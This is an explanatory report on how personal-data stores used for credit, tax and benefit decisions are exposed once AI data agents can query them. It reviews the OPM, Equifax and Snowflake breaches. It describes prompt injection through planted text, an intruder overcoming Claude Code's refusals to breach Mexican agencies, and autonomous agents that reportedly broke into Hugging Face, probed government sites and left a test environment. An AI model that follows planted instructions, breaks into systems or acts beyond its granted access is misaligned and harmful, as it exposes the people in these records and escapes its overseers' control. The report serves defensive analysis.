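# The security of personal-data stores built for automated decisions when AI agents can query them

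## What is a decision-support data store, and what changes when an AI agent can query it?

A decision-support data store is a large collection of records that an organisation keeps so that its staff or software can use them to make decisions. This report covers stores that hold records about people, such as what they earn and owe, where they live and which benefits they claim. Lenders, tax authorities, welfare offices, insurers and large companies all run them. In the past two years, many of these organisations have begun to connect AI agents to their stores. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Agents let staff search a store in plain language, but intruders can also use them to break in.

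### Three kinds of store and the decisions they feed

The credit file is the most familiar kind of decision-support data store. Credit bureaus collect payment data from lenders and sell reports on individuals. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit report?* lists what a report often contains: names, current and former addresses, birth date, Social Security number, the balance and payment history of each account, missed payments, bankruptcies and civil suits. Lenders use the report to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Insurers, landlords and phone companies may also consult it, as may employers if the applicant agrees. Equifax advertises a cloud system that merges its data sets into a "360-degree view" of consumers, partly to speed up "high-volume credit decisions".

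Governments hold the second kind, tax and benefit records. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has run a system called Connect since 2010. It combines HMRC's own data with data from outside sources, including the firms that process card payments for shops, and maps links in the data to help choose cases for investigation. About 4,300 staff have access, according to GHLD's *Connect boosts HMRC compliance yield*. The law firm Pinsent Masons credits Connect with £4.6 billion of additional tax in 2024/25, according to IFA Magazine. Benefit payments depend on the same kind of matching. An HMRC official, Jonathan Athow, told a UK Parliament committee that the benefits department had sent HMRC a list of people who had received cost-of-living payments, so that nobody got one twice.

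The third kind is customer data in a company's cloud warehouse, a rented central database into which the company copies records from its sales, billing and support systems so that analysts can query them together. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists customer records, financial transactions and healthcare data among the usual contents of such databases. The decisions made with this data are more varied and less visible to the people they affect. A bank may use its warehouse to spot fraud or set credit limits, and a shop may use its own to choose who gets an offer. These warehouses can be very large. OpenAI's data platform holds 70,000 datasets and serves more than 3,500 internal users, according to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026).

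Theft from any of these stores does harm because the records contain what a stranger needs to impersonate someone, and a victim can change a password but not a birth date. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) quotes Jim Clifford, who directs return-integrity work at the US tax agency, the IRS, as saying "your tax returns are gold" to fraudsters. Clifford estimates that the agency faces about 1 billion attempts a month to obtain information without authorisation.

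Altering a record is less noticeable than leaking it, but the next decision will be based on false data. Credit reporting gives some idea of how much wrong data matters to people, even when no attacker put it there. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023) treats inaccurate and disputed data as an ongoing policy problem, and notes that credit reporting accounted for more than three quarters of the complaints the CFPB received in 2022. Not all of those complaints concerned errors. An attacker who could change records could do the same damage to chosen people, or send a benefit payment to a different bank account.

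### How a data agent answers a question

Organisations are already connecting agents to all three kinds of store. The credit bureau TransUnion (2026) announced an agent that turns plain-language questions into analyses of its credit data. Its data scientists were using the agent by March, and the company planned to open it to customers within months. Its rival Experian has built an "Agent Operating System" that links other companies' agents to its data platform, and its first partner spoke of automating decisions "from fraud detection to credit risk", according to PYMNTS's *Experian Readies Agentic AI to Overhaul Legacy Lending Processes*. The bank BNY is letting employees build agents that use and act on its data, according to EMARKETER's *AI agent from TransUnion joins financial data query trend*. The IRS is piloting an agent that reads taxpayers' letters in suspected fraud cases, summarises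 them and builds a case file for an employee, who makes the decision.

Most of these are data agents, AI agents that query, join and summarise data, unlike chatbots that look up documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how many open orders a customer has. No document contains that number, so the system has to run code against the database to compute it from live records.

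A hypothetical benefits office pays housing, disability and child benefits in forty districts. Its data store holds 2 million records, one per claimant, with 50,000 in each district. Each record has a name, birth date, address, bank account, income and list of household members, and disability claims include medical notes. The store also holds scanned letters from claimants. Twenty caseworkers in each district decide the claims there, and a scoring program selects claims for fraud review. The office has just connected a data agent to the store, and a caseworker asks it how many families in their district have waited more than thirty days for a housing decision.

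1. The agent reads descriptions of the tables: their names, their columns, any notes that staff have written, and the keys that link one table to another. In Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, the documentation of a widely sold data agent, this context also includes sample values from selected columns, so a little real data can reach the model before any query exists.
2. It works out what the words refer to ("my district", "waited") and writes a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for questioning databases. The queries that Databricks' agent generates are always read-only, meaning that they cannot change records. Not every agent has that limit.
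3. It runs the query under some account. The database sees a login and applies whatever permissions belong to that login.
4. It reads the rows that come back. If they look wrong, it tries again. Xu and colleagues give the case of a query that returns zero rows because of a faulty join or filter, which their agent investigates and corrects without being told. In what Databricks calls Agent mode, one question can set off several queries, each shaped by the results of the last.
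5. It composes an answer in plain language, often with the source tables named: 312 families.

Which records the agent can reach depends on step three. A service account is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person, and it is often shared by everyone who uses the program. Delegated access limits an agent to what the person it is working for can reach. If the benefits office runs its agent on a service account that can read the whole store, the agent can read all 2 million records when it answers a caseworker's question. With delegated access, it can read at most the 50,000 records that the caseworker can.

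Wang and colleagues identify shared accounts with broader privileges than the current user's as a distinct risk of data agents. Some vendors have designed their products to avoid this risk. Databricks runs the query on computing power that the agent's author provides, but checks access to the data against the identity of the person asking, and a question about forbidden data returns an empty response. Microsoft's *Explain how Unity Catalog governs Genie answers across surfaces* describes the same rule for questions asked through Teams, where the query runs under the asker's identity and the database applies that person's permissions each time. OpenAI's internal agent also works this way. These are the vendors' own accounts, and each customer still has to set the underlying permissions correctly.

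### Why a check on the final answer is no longer enough

When a language model only answered questions, an organisation could protect privacy at one checkpoint, by filtering the model's answers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on privacy in AI agents, gives five reasons why a data agent removes that single checkpoint.

A data agent draws on many sources at once. OpenAI's agent, for example, uses the company's warehouse, its Slack messages, its Google Docs and Notion pages, and the open web. Access controls differ between sources. A database usually has permissions on its tables, but a spreadsheet or a folder of scanned letters usually has no comparable permissions, so an agent that can open the file can read all of it.

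The reason that matters most in practice is that an agent works in several steps. Sensitive data passes through the query, the rows it returns, the data the agent sends to another tool and the notes it writes for itself, all before the agent gives an answer. If the benefits agent is asked for a count and fetches 312 complete records to count them itself, those families' medical notes are now in the model's working text, and perhaps in a log that technicians and an outside supplier can read. A filter on the final answer would not catch this, because the answer contains only the number 312.

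An agent with memory can save data in one session and reveal it to a different user in another. Xu and colleagues' agent saves corrections so that it does not repeat mistakes, and it can store them for one person or for everyone. Its designers intend this for matters like how to filter an experiment, and the agent asks the user before saving. But if an agent saved a note about a claimant to a memory shared across forty districts, it could reveal that person's data to users in any of them.

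Agents also act with authority that someone has given them, and they often hold broader permissions than any one task needs. An agent that goes wrong can therefore reach far more than the request requires. Delegated access only partly solves this, because it limits the agent to what the caseworker may read. That is 50,000 records, while the question about waiting times needed only a few columns from the housing claims.

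The fifth reason is that the more an agent redacts or withholds to protect data, the less useful its answers become. Unlike the other four, this does not itself remove the checkpoint, but it explains why an office cannot make up for them by filtering more strictly. If the office strips the addresses from the benefits records, the agent can no longer notice thirty claims from one flat.

Some of these risks are not new, since a human analyst with too much access could also read data a task did not require and leave copies behind. The larger change is that people may no longer see each step. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that a simple interface issues one query, which the user could read, while a more autonomous agent chooses its sources and combines results with no person inspecting each action. Some builders try to make the steps visible again. OpenAI's agent shows its assumptions and steps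 beside each answer, and TransUnion's explains its reasoning in plain language. This helps the person asking to catch a wrong number, but it does much less for the claimant, because the person reading the steps has just received the excess data. Filters on the final answer are still useful because agents sometimes state outright what they should withhold, but these filters no longer cover most of the path the data takes.

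### Three ways an agent can figure in a breach

Someone outside the organisation can direct an agent to look for weaknesses in the data store, get in and sort through the data, even if the organisation has no agents of its own.

An attacker can also redirect the organisation's own agent during its ordinary work by planting text for it to read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent reads the text as material for its task but follows it as an instruction. The usual aim is exfiltration, moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. The attacker need not log in. In most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues study, an outsider plants the text and an employee later triggers it unknowingly with a normal question. The benefits office takes in outside text every day in claimants' letters, and the IRS pilot also handles letters from outside. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That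 Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* distinguishes this kind of attack from hackers' earlier use of AI tools. In this case, the security firm Radware had found a way to make ChatGPT itself steal a user's email. OpenAI patched the flaw in September 2025, and Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The remaining possibility is that a legitimate agent with too much access exposes data without any attacker. For example, the benefits agent, whose service account can read every record, might answer a caseworker's question about one family with the records of a family of the same name in another district. A reported case at Meta in March 2026 is similar in that nobody meant any harm, though it is not a clean example because a person made the change that exposed the data. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer asked a technical question on an internal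 forum, a colleague had an agent analyse it, and the agent gave a response without permission. An employee acted on the agent's bad advice, and for more than two hours engineers could access large amounts of company data they had no right to see.

The roles need different defences because they leave different traces. An intruder's agent must get in through a security flaw or a stolen login, and an office can watch for both. A redirected agent works under a valid login, in the session of an employee who has done nothing wrong. When an agent has too much access, the logs may show no violation, since its permissions allowed every query.

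A few recent incidents fit none of the three. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describing an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had driven "end to end". The system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's models. In September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites in unexpected ways, though it found that they had reached only public information. The research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education site and failed. To the affected organisation, such an agent looks like an intruder's tool, though there may be no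 human intruder behind it.

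## What do the large breaches before AI agents show?

Intruders stole data from decision-support stores well before anyone connected AI agents to them. In three thefts from the kinds of store that agents are now gaining access to, intruders took files used for security clearances from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), identity data on more than 145 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, and customer data from companies that rent data warehouses from the cloud provider Snowflake. Investigators traced how each theft happened, so the three cases provide a baseline for how these stores fail when no agent is involved.

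### Clearance files at the Office of Personnel Management

OPM is the US government's central personnel office, and agencies used its store to help decide whom to employ and whom to trust with secrets. *Information Security* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reports that more than 100 federal agencies relied on OPM's investigations. OPM carried out about 2.2 million background checks a year, more than 95 percent of the government's total. The files held what applicants had disclosed about their relatives, homes, money and criminal records, and some held investigators' interview findings. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2016), the files often recorded whether an applicant had sought mental health care, used illegal drugs or run into debt through gambling.

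In mid-2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former employees and, in a related theft, background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 3.6 million people were in both sets, so the total was 22.1 million. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, 19.7 million of the 21.5 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly their spouses or partners. The intruders also took the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people.

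Most accounts blame the OPM breach on hackers working with the Chinese government, and the damage went beyond identity theft. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers posing as State Department staff were not in OPM's files. Krebs on Security cites a Washington Post report that the CIA pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy because anyone with the stolen files could work out which diplomats were missing from them.

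The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the committee's Republican majority staff. Krebs on Security sets out its timeline. In March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM watched the intruder for weeks to learn what they were after, then removed them on May 27. But on May 7 a second intruder had logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations. This intruder installed malware, kept a backdoor, and remained in the network after the first was removed. They took the investigation files in July and August 2014 and the personnel records in December, and began taking the fingerprints in March 2015. OPM found the first sign of this intruder on April 15, 2015, more than eleven months after the login.

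The House Oversight Committee notes that the personnel records were stored in a shared data centre at the Interior Department, so the intruder's access extended beyond OPM's own systems.

OPM's auditors had been warning the agency about its security for years. Esser's statement to Congress from the office of the agency's inspector general, *OPM* (2015), traced some of the problems back to fiscal year 2007. The office's 2014 audit found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems lacked a valid authorisation, the security review that every federal system must pass before it runs. Two of the 11 hosted more than 65 percent of the systems that OPM itself operated, and two others belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The auditors recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down, but OPM shut down none. It also had no accurate list of its own servers and databases.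 More than 95 percent of its workstations required an identity card to join the network, but none of the 47 major applications required one.

OPM did not always accept these findings. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing record, *Under Attack* (2016), shows the chairman reading out the auditors' complaints for every year from 2009 to 2014. In 2012 OPM's technology office had objected to the auditors' rating, partly because it said it had lost no sensitive data that year. The auditors replied that it had, in numerous incidents. Still, a missing authorisation means that nobody has finished checking a system, not that it has a known flaw. The inspector general, Patrick McFarland, told the senators only that OPM's failures "may have" led to the breaches.

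What the OPM intruders took or changed will stay partly unknown. OPM kept such poor logs that the House report concluded the country would never know for certain which documents were stolen, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). IAPP's *Federal CIO backs OPM director, DHS clarifies breach timeline in OPM hack* reports that Andy Ozment, a senior Homeland Security official, said the intruders had access that would have let them alter records. Ozment had no proof that they did, and said colleagues in the field would think it unlikely. An intruder who can alter clearance records could delete information that should have disqualified someone.

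OPM's director resigned in July 2015, and Congress later required ten years of identity protection for those affected. OPM was slow to fix its security. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* found up to 23 major systems running without valid authorisation, twice as many as the year before. GAO's *Information Security* (2018) reported that by September 2018 OPM had carried out 51 of GAO's 80 recommendations and had still not shown that it had reset all its passwords after the breach.

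### Identity data at Equifax

Equifax sold identity checks to the tax agency, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service, in addition to the credit files that lenders and others consult. Such checks typically use a person's credit file to create questions that only that person should be able to answer.

GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) reports that attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach accessed personal data on at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly 1 million elsewhere. They took names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and driver's licence numbers, though not every item for every person, and about 209,000 payment card numbers. Equifax identified victims by matching the partial data that was stolen against databases the attackers had not accessed, including its core credit-reporting databases. The attackers therefore seem to have taken identifying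 information but not full credit histories.

The Equifax attackers got in through a website where people upload documents to dispute errors in their credit reports. On March 8, 2017, US-CERT warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, the widely used software that the website ran on. Two days later, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it. Equifax had sent the warning to its administrators, but the people who should have fixed the website never received it because the mailing list was out of date. Equifax also scanned its network a week after the warning but missed the flaw.

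Attackers began to extract data on May 13. The website was connected to three databases. In one repository the attackers found usernames and passwords that Equifax had stored without encryption, and these gave them access to 48 more databases unrelated to disputes. They ran about 9,000 queries in all and moved the results out in small pieces.

Equifax had a device that should have detected the theft by inspecting network traffic. The device needed a digital certificate to read encrypted traffic, and the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. On July 29, some 76 days into the theft, an administrator renewed it during a routine check and then noticed commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax took the website offline the next day.

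The attackers had not erased Equifax's logs, so the company could rerun their queries on a separate system and see what each one had returned. This allowed a far more accurate count of victims than OPM's logs could have, but staff at first recorded one query as having returned nothing when it had returned data on about 2.5 million people.

Equifax's federal customers learned of the theft when the public did, on September 7, because their contracts required notice only of breaches in the systems that served them. The IRS later rewrote one contract to require notice within an hour and suspended another. The Postal Service replaced some of its identity questions with codes mailed to people's homes. In June 2018, eight state banking regulators ordered Equifax to improve its audits, patching and board oversight of security. GAO relied on documents and interviews from Equifax and its consultant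 and did not test the company's security itself, so the list of causes comes largely from Equifax.

### Customer warehouses on Snowflake

Each Snowflake customer chooses what to store in its warehouse and how to use the data, so the 2024 thefts were not tied to one kind of decision. The known victims included the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*.

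SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that a criminal group had logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts with the customers' own usernames and passwords. Malware had earlier stolen these from computers that did not belong to Snowflake. The intruders did not break into Snowflake's own corporate systems. This Week Health's *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*, which summarizes Mandiant's findings, adds that the accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity beyond the password, and that customers had left some passwords unchanged for years.

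Most accounts of the Snowflake customer breaches give the number 165, but they disagree about what it counts. SecurityWeek describes 165 affected organisations, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 were warned they had potentially been exposed. The second reading is safer, and the number of confirmed thefts may be smaller. None of these accounts gives a total for the people whose records the group took.

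There is no single figure for how long the thefts went unnoticed, because each customer's warehouse was breached separately. The first theft came to light in April 2024, when investigators traced stolen database records to one customer's warehouse, according to Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft*. In that case, at least, outsiders detected the theft. There is no public record of customers ignoring a specific warning comparable to OPM's audits or the notice that Equifax mislaid.

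The group offered the data for sale and demanded money from the victims. Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* reports that the group made more than $2 million and that one alleged member was a software engineer in Ontario.

### Comparing the causes

| Cause | OPM | Equifax | Snowflake customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or weak credentials | Yes. A contractor's login, and no major application required an identity card | Not for entry. Stored passwords then opened 48 more databases | Yes. Stolen passwords, with no second check |
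| Unpatched software | Not shown to be the way in | Yes. A flaw made public two days before the first scan | No sign of it |
| Missing segmentation (walls between systems) | Probably. One intruder reached three sets of records, one of them at another department | Yes. Three databases became 51 | Not reported |
| Missing encryption | Some data, but a valid login would have got round it | Passwords, yes. Records, unknown | Not reported |
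| Late detection | More than 11 months | About 76 days | Varied. The first known case came to light from outside |
| Excess retention | Possibly. Files from 2000 and earlier | Not among the causes GAO lists | Not reported |

The row on encryption needs the most explanation, because encryption might not have prevented these breaches. OPM's director told Congress that the agency's older systems could not always support it. Ozment replied that it would not have mattered, according to Federal News Network, because an intruder with a user's credentials sees the data just as the user does. A database decrypts records for any login that it accepts. Encryption protects against someone who copies the files without logging in, and none of the three accounts describes a theft of that kind. TechTarget's *What the GAO Report missed about the Equifax data breach* fairly criticizes GAO for not discussing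 whether encryption could have protected the stolen records. GAO's report does establish that unencrypted passwords let the thieves move from one database to the next.

Retention is the least documented cause. OPM says that anyone it had investigated since 2000 was very likely among the victims and that some people investigated earlier were too. With about 2.2 million investigations a year, one year's files could have covered at most 2.2 million of the 19.7 million applicants, so most were exposed because OPM kept files for longer than a year. The retention was not necessarily excessive, because OPM reinvestigates people and may need their old files to do so. The official reports do not establish whether it needed to keep fifteen years of files on systems that one intruder could reach.

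### Did ordinary failures do most of the damage?

The Equifax breach is the strongest evidence that basic safeguards could have prevented or limited these thefts. Equifax failed to install a patch that would have closed the attackers' way in, and it let a certificate expire, which disabled the device that should have detected the theft. Renewing the certificate came close to a controlled test, because the device had missed the theft for 76 days and detected it after the renewal. The Snowflake thefts are nearly as clear, since a stolen password is of little use against an account that also requires a second form of authentication.

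It is harder to say whether two-factor login would have prevented the OPM breach. The House committee calls the breach preventable and argues that two-factor login, which OPM adopted for remote access in early 2015, would have shut the intruder out. The dates do not quite support this. Ozment said the new login checks had stopped unauthorised access from January 2015, but in the committee's timeline the theft of fingerprints began that March. Perhaps the intruder was by then using a backdoor and no longer needed to log in, in which case the checks came too late. Two-factor login would still have helped in May 2014, when the intruder arrived with only a contractor's credentials. But this was probably a state intelligence operation, with another intruder already inside the network, and such an adversary may well have found another route.

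The inspector general's office had documented the weaknesses described in the House report before the theft. The report's central charge therefore does not depend on the judgment of its Republican staff, whose possible political bias is a concern because they were judging an agency in a Democratic administration.

A more general difficulty is that ordinary security failures are common. GAO has listed the security of federal information systems as a government-wide high risk since 1997. Weak controls help explain how the intruders succeeded, but if most agencies had them, they do not alone explain why OPM suffered this theft and other agencies did not. OPM also held the files that a foreign intelligence service would most want.

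In each of these breaches, a small foothold led to a very large store of data. The other half of the conclusion, that the damage depended on how much one login could reach, describes the Snowflake thefts well but needs rewording to fit the other two. At OPM, one login let the intruder in, but reaching the data took malware and two months of moving through the network. At Equifax, the attackers entered through a software flaw without a login, then used stored passwords to get from three databases to 51. Had Equifax isolated the dispute website, the same flaw and expired certificate would have exposed only three databases.

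Even so, these three cases cannot show how often narrow permissions keep a theft small. Congress and GAO investigate large breaches, which happen only when the intruder can reach a lot of data. They rarely report at length on thefts that stopped at one database.

### What the three cases leave open about agents

The finding about reach carries over most directly to stores that AI agents can query. In the hypothetical benefits office, a person or program with the stolen password to a service account that can read the whole store gets forty times as many records as a caseworker's login would give. Equifax's attackers likewise reached far more data once they found the stored passwords.

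The second OPM intruder logged in at the start of May 2014 and began taking investigation files in July. The intruder presumably spent part of that time finding the files, which an AI agent might do quickly. The three cases don't show how much time an agent would save, or whether defenders would notice sooner because it moved so fast.

AI agents could also make detection harder by increasing the number of legitimate queries. Equifax's attackers ran about 9,000 queries in 76 days, or roughly 118 a day, and company officials said afterwards that a limit on query frequency would have made a difference, since normal operations needed far fewer. If each of the benefits office's 800 caseworkers asked the agent one question a day, and the agent ran three queries to answer it, that would make 2,400 legitimate queries a day, and 118 more would add about 5 percent. A limit on each person's queries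 might still catch the thief, but only if the database can identify whose question each query serves, which it can't do when everyone shares a service account.

In all three cases the intruder had no right to access the data. The largest gap in the record is the lack of cases where access was authorised, such as a program that followed instructions planted in a letter, or an employee whose permitted questions added up to something the office meant to withhold. A second proof of identity would not stop either, because the right person or program is logging in. Their absence from these investigations is weak evidence about how common they will be, since few organisations had data agents when the thefts took place.

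A later theft involved connections more like those that agents use. In August 2025, Larsen, Lin and colleagues reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that intruders had taken data from companies' accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records, through Drift, a sales tool linked to those accounts. The intruders had Drift's access tokens, the stored keys that let one program into another without anyone typing a password. The investigators, who work for Google and Mandiant, advised every Drift customer to treat all the tokens that the tool held as potentially compromised. An agent that connects to a data warehouse, a mailbox and a document store may hold a key to each, and a thief who has those keys bypasses the login check that would have protected Snowflake's customers.

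## Have intruders used AI agents against stores of personal data?

Yes. If the investigators' figures are right, one theft involved more records than Equifax lost. Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) describes an intrusion into nine Mexican government bodies in which commercial AI systems did much of the work. In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency announced that it had received its first notification of a breach that the victim blamed on an AI agent. In October South Korean officials said they believed AI agents had broken into several banks.

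The evidence for these cases is uneven. In the Mexican case, Gambit, an Israeli security firm, had the intruder's conversations with the AI, but the country's tax authority and electoral institute both denied a breach. The evidence for the Spanish case is one company's notice to the regulator.

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes an earlier campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025. The company said suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations around the world and had got into a few.

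### Nine government bodies in Mexico

The Mexican intrusions ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, names the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility among the targets. Gambit counts 195 million identities with detailed tax records, 15.5 million vehicle registrations with owners' names and addresses, and almost 6 million property records. It also lists 295 records of births, deaths and marriages, which may be a misprint because the number is so much smaller than the others.

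The tax records must cover well below 195 million living people, because Mexico's population is only about 130 million. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) reports that the 195 million includes entities as well as individuals. Old or duplicate registrations could account for some of the remaining difference.

Gambit at first blamed a small group. According to Check Point, another security firm, Gambit had concluded by April, when it published a technical report, that one person was responsible. Gambit has not named a suspect and doubts that a foreign government was involved.

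The operator used two AI systems for different jobs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write and run commands, and it handled most of the break-in. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives Gambit's estimate that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote activity. The operator wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Claude refused some requests, but the operator overcame the refusals.

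The 75% is a share of activity, not of planning. A person chose to attack the Mexican government and kept giving Claude instructions for weeks. But Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the intruder had also asked Claude which other systems might hold government identities, and he took this as a sign that some of the intrusions were opportunistic.

The other system, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, read what the operator had stolen. A custom program passed it material from 305 internal servers, and it wrote 2,597 reports on their contents. The operator then gave the reports to Claude. According to Simpson, the reports identified which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use.

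Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that the intruder also built a live service for querying the tax authority's records and a tool for forging tax certificates. Simpson thought the aim might be to create false identities. In February, Gambit could not say what, if anything, the intruder had done with the identities.

The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco also denied a breach and said only federal networks had been affected. Claims Journal reported that Mexican officials said in December they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it could not establish whether these were related to Claude.

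Despite these denials, others support part of Gambit's account. Its researchers found the intruder's conversations in publicly accessible material, and Check Point says they recovered evidence from servers that the attacker controlled. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned the accounts. The two companies best placed to see how the intruder used AI therefore agree that someone was misusing their models. Neither has confirmed how much data left the agencies, and the counts of stolen records come only from Gambit.

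A clean access log is weak evidence that nothing happened, because an intruder who uses a valid login leaves entries that look like an employee's, and logs can be as incomplete as OPM's were. But Gambit had commercial reasons to present the case dramatically. It published the research when it announced that it had raised $61 million, and it argues that organisations should put recovery from attacks first. The safest reading is that an intruder used AI agents against Mexican government systems and took a large amount of data, though the exact totals are uncertain.

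OpenAI said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its usage policies, yet Gambit says GPT-4.1 produced thousands of reports on stolen files. Both statements could be true. A request to summarise a server's contents looks more like ordinary office work than a request to break into the server does, and the model may have been unable to tell that the files were stolen. If so, a model's refusals are a better defence against the break-in than against what an intruder does with the data afterwards.

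### A breach notified in Spain

*Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a case described by Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. According to the agency, the agent logged in to a company's network, searched an application by itself until it found a flaw, and used the flaw to change personal data and reach invoices.

The most unusual part is that the victim reports data was changed. Officials had no proof of any alteration at OPM. Markovic does not say how many people were affected or what the agent changed.

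Francisco Pérez Bes, the agency's deputy director, warned against drawing conclusions yet because the information came from the affected company's notification and needed further analysis. He said one notification could not establish a trend, but called it a significant sign that such attacks were no longer a theoretical risk. He added that an attacker's use of a particular AI model does not mean that anyone compromised the model or that its maker designed it for attacks. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) treats the agent's role as an allegation under investigation. *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (Qué!, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed which company was attacked, which model the attacker used or who launched the attack.

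The agent's role is also harder to prove here than in Mexico. A company under attack can see the requests that reach its systems, but not whether a person, a script or a language model wrote them. Requests that adapt quickly to each failure may suggest an agent, but a skilled person with good tools can produce similar ones. Gambit avoided this problem because it had the conversations between the intruder and the model. Unless the Spanish investigators find comparable evidence, the company's belief that it faced an agent may remain an inference from the pattern of the attack.

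### Banks and shops

*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that intruders exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. The data included records that lenders use, such as borrowing histories and incomes. The breaches came to light on September 30, 2026, and officials believe the intruders used a Chinese cybersecurity tool called Artex AI.

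This theft was small for credit data, since Equifax lost records on about two thousand times as many people. The attribution to AI agents is also tentative. President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of agents in at least some of the attacks. The authorities had found 33 internet addresses that the intruders used, but an address alone is not enough to identify the software behind a connection as an agent.

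Other intruders have targeted payment cards. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Gambit found AI agents had breached 27 companies, stolen 600,000 credit-card records and installed software on retail sites to copy customers' card details. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) attributes the campaign to one operator who automated more than 100 attacks. If each attack had a different target, about a quarter or fewer succeeded.

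Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reported in October that a hacker had allegedly used agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites. Researchers estimated the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. The campaign may overlap with the one Gambit described, so the two counts should not be added together.

### A security test of McKinsey's AI platform

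Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use an internal AI platform called Lilli to search the firm's research and discuss their work. On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, used an agent to try to break into it. McKinsey had not asked for the test, but its public policy invites outsiders to report security flaws. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started without a login and within two hours had "full read and write access to the entire production database".

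CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and the names of 728,000 files in the database. The database also held the standing instructions that tell Lilli's model how to behave. Anyone able to change those instructions could have changed the advice Lilli gave to more than 40,000 employees. CodeWall's warning that such a change would leave no log trail is too sweeping, because a company can record changes to its databases. CodeWall says it took only the access it needed to confirm the flaws. It told McKinsey about them on March 1, and McKinsey closed the openings the next day.

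McKinsey said that it fixed the problems within hours and that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data, D'Angelo reports in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. According to CyberMaterial, McKinsey also maintained that the files themselves had stayed secure even though their names were visible. CodeWall had already called the file names sensitive in themselves.

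The two accounts are compatible because CodeWall described what its agent could reach, while McKinsey described what anyone had read. An agent can count 46.5 million messages without reading them. For the people whose data is in a store, what the agent could reach is still the more useful measure of the flaw, because a thief would have gone on to read the messages. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing firm Promptfoo, notes that CodeWall did not publish its exact inputs, so outsiders cannot fully check its account.

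The test was also not fully autonomous, because CodeWall's staff had built the agent for this kind of attack and agreed to the target. CodeWall says the agent suggested McKinsey and then worked with no person involved. A few agents have needed even less direction. Markovic notes that Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during security evaluations in 2026, after an error left the test environment connected to the internet.

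### What the agents added

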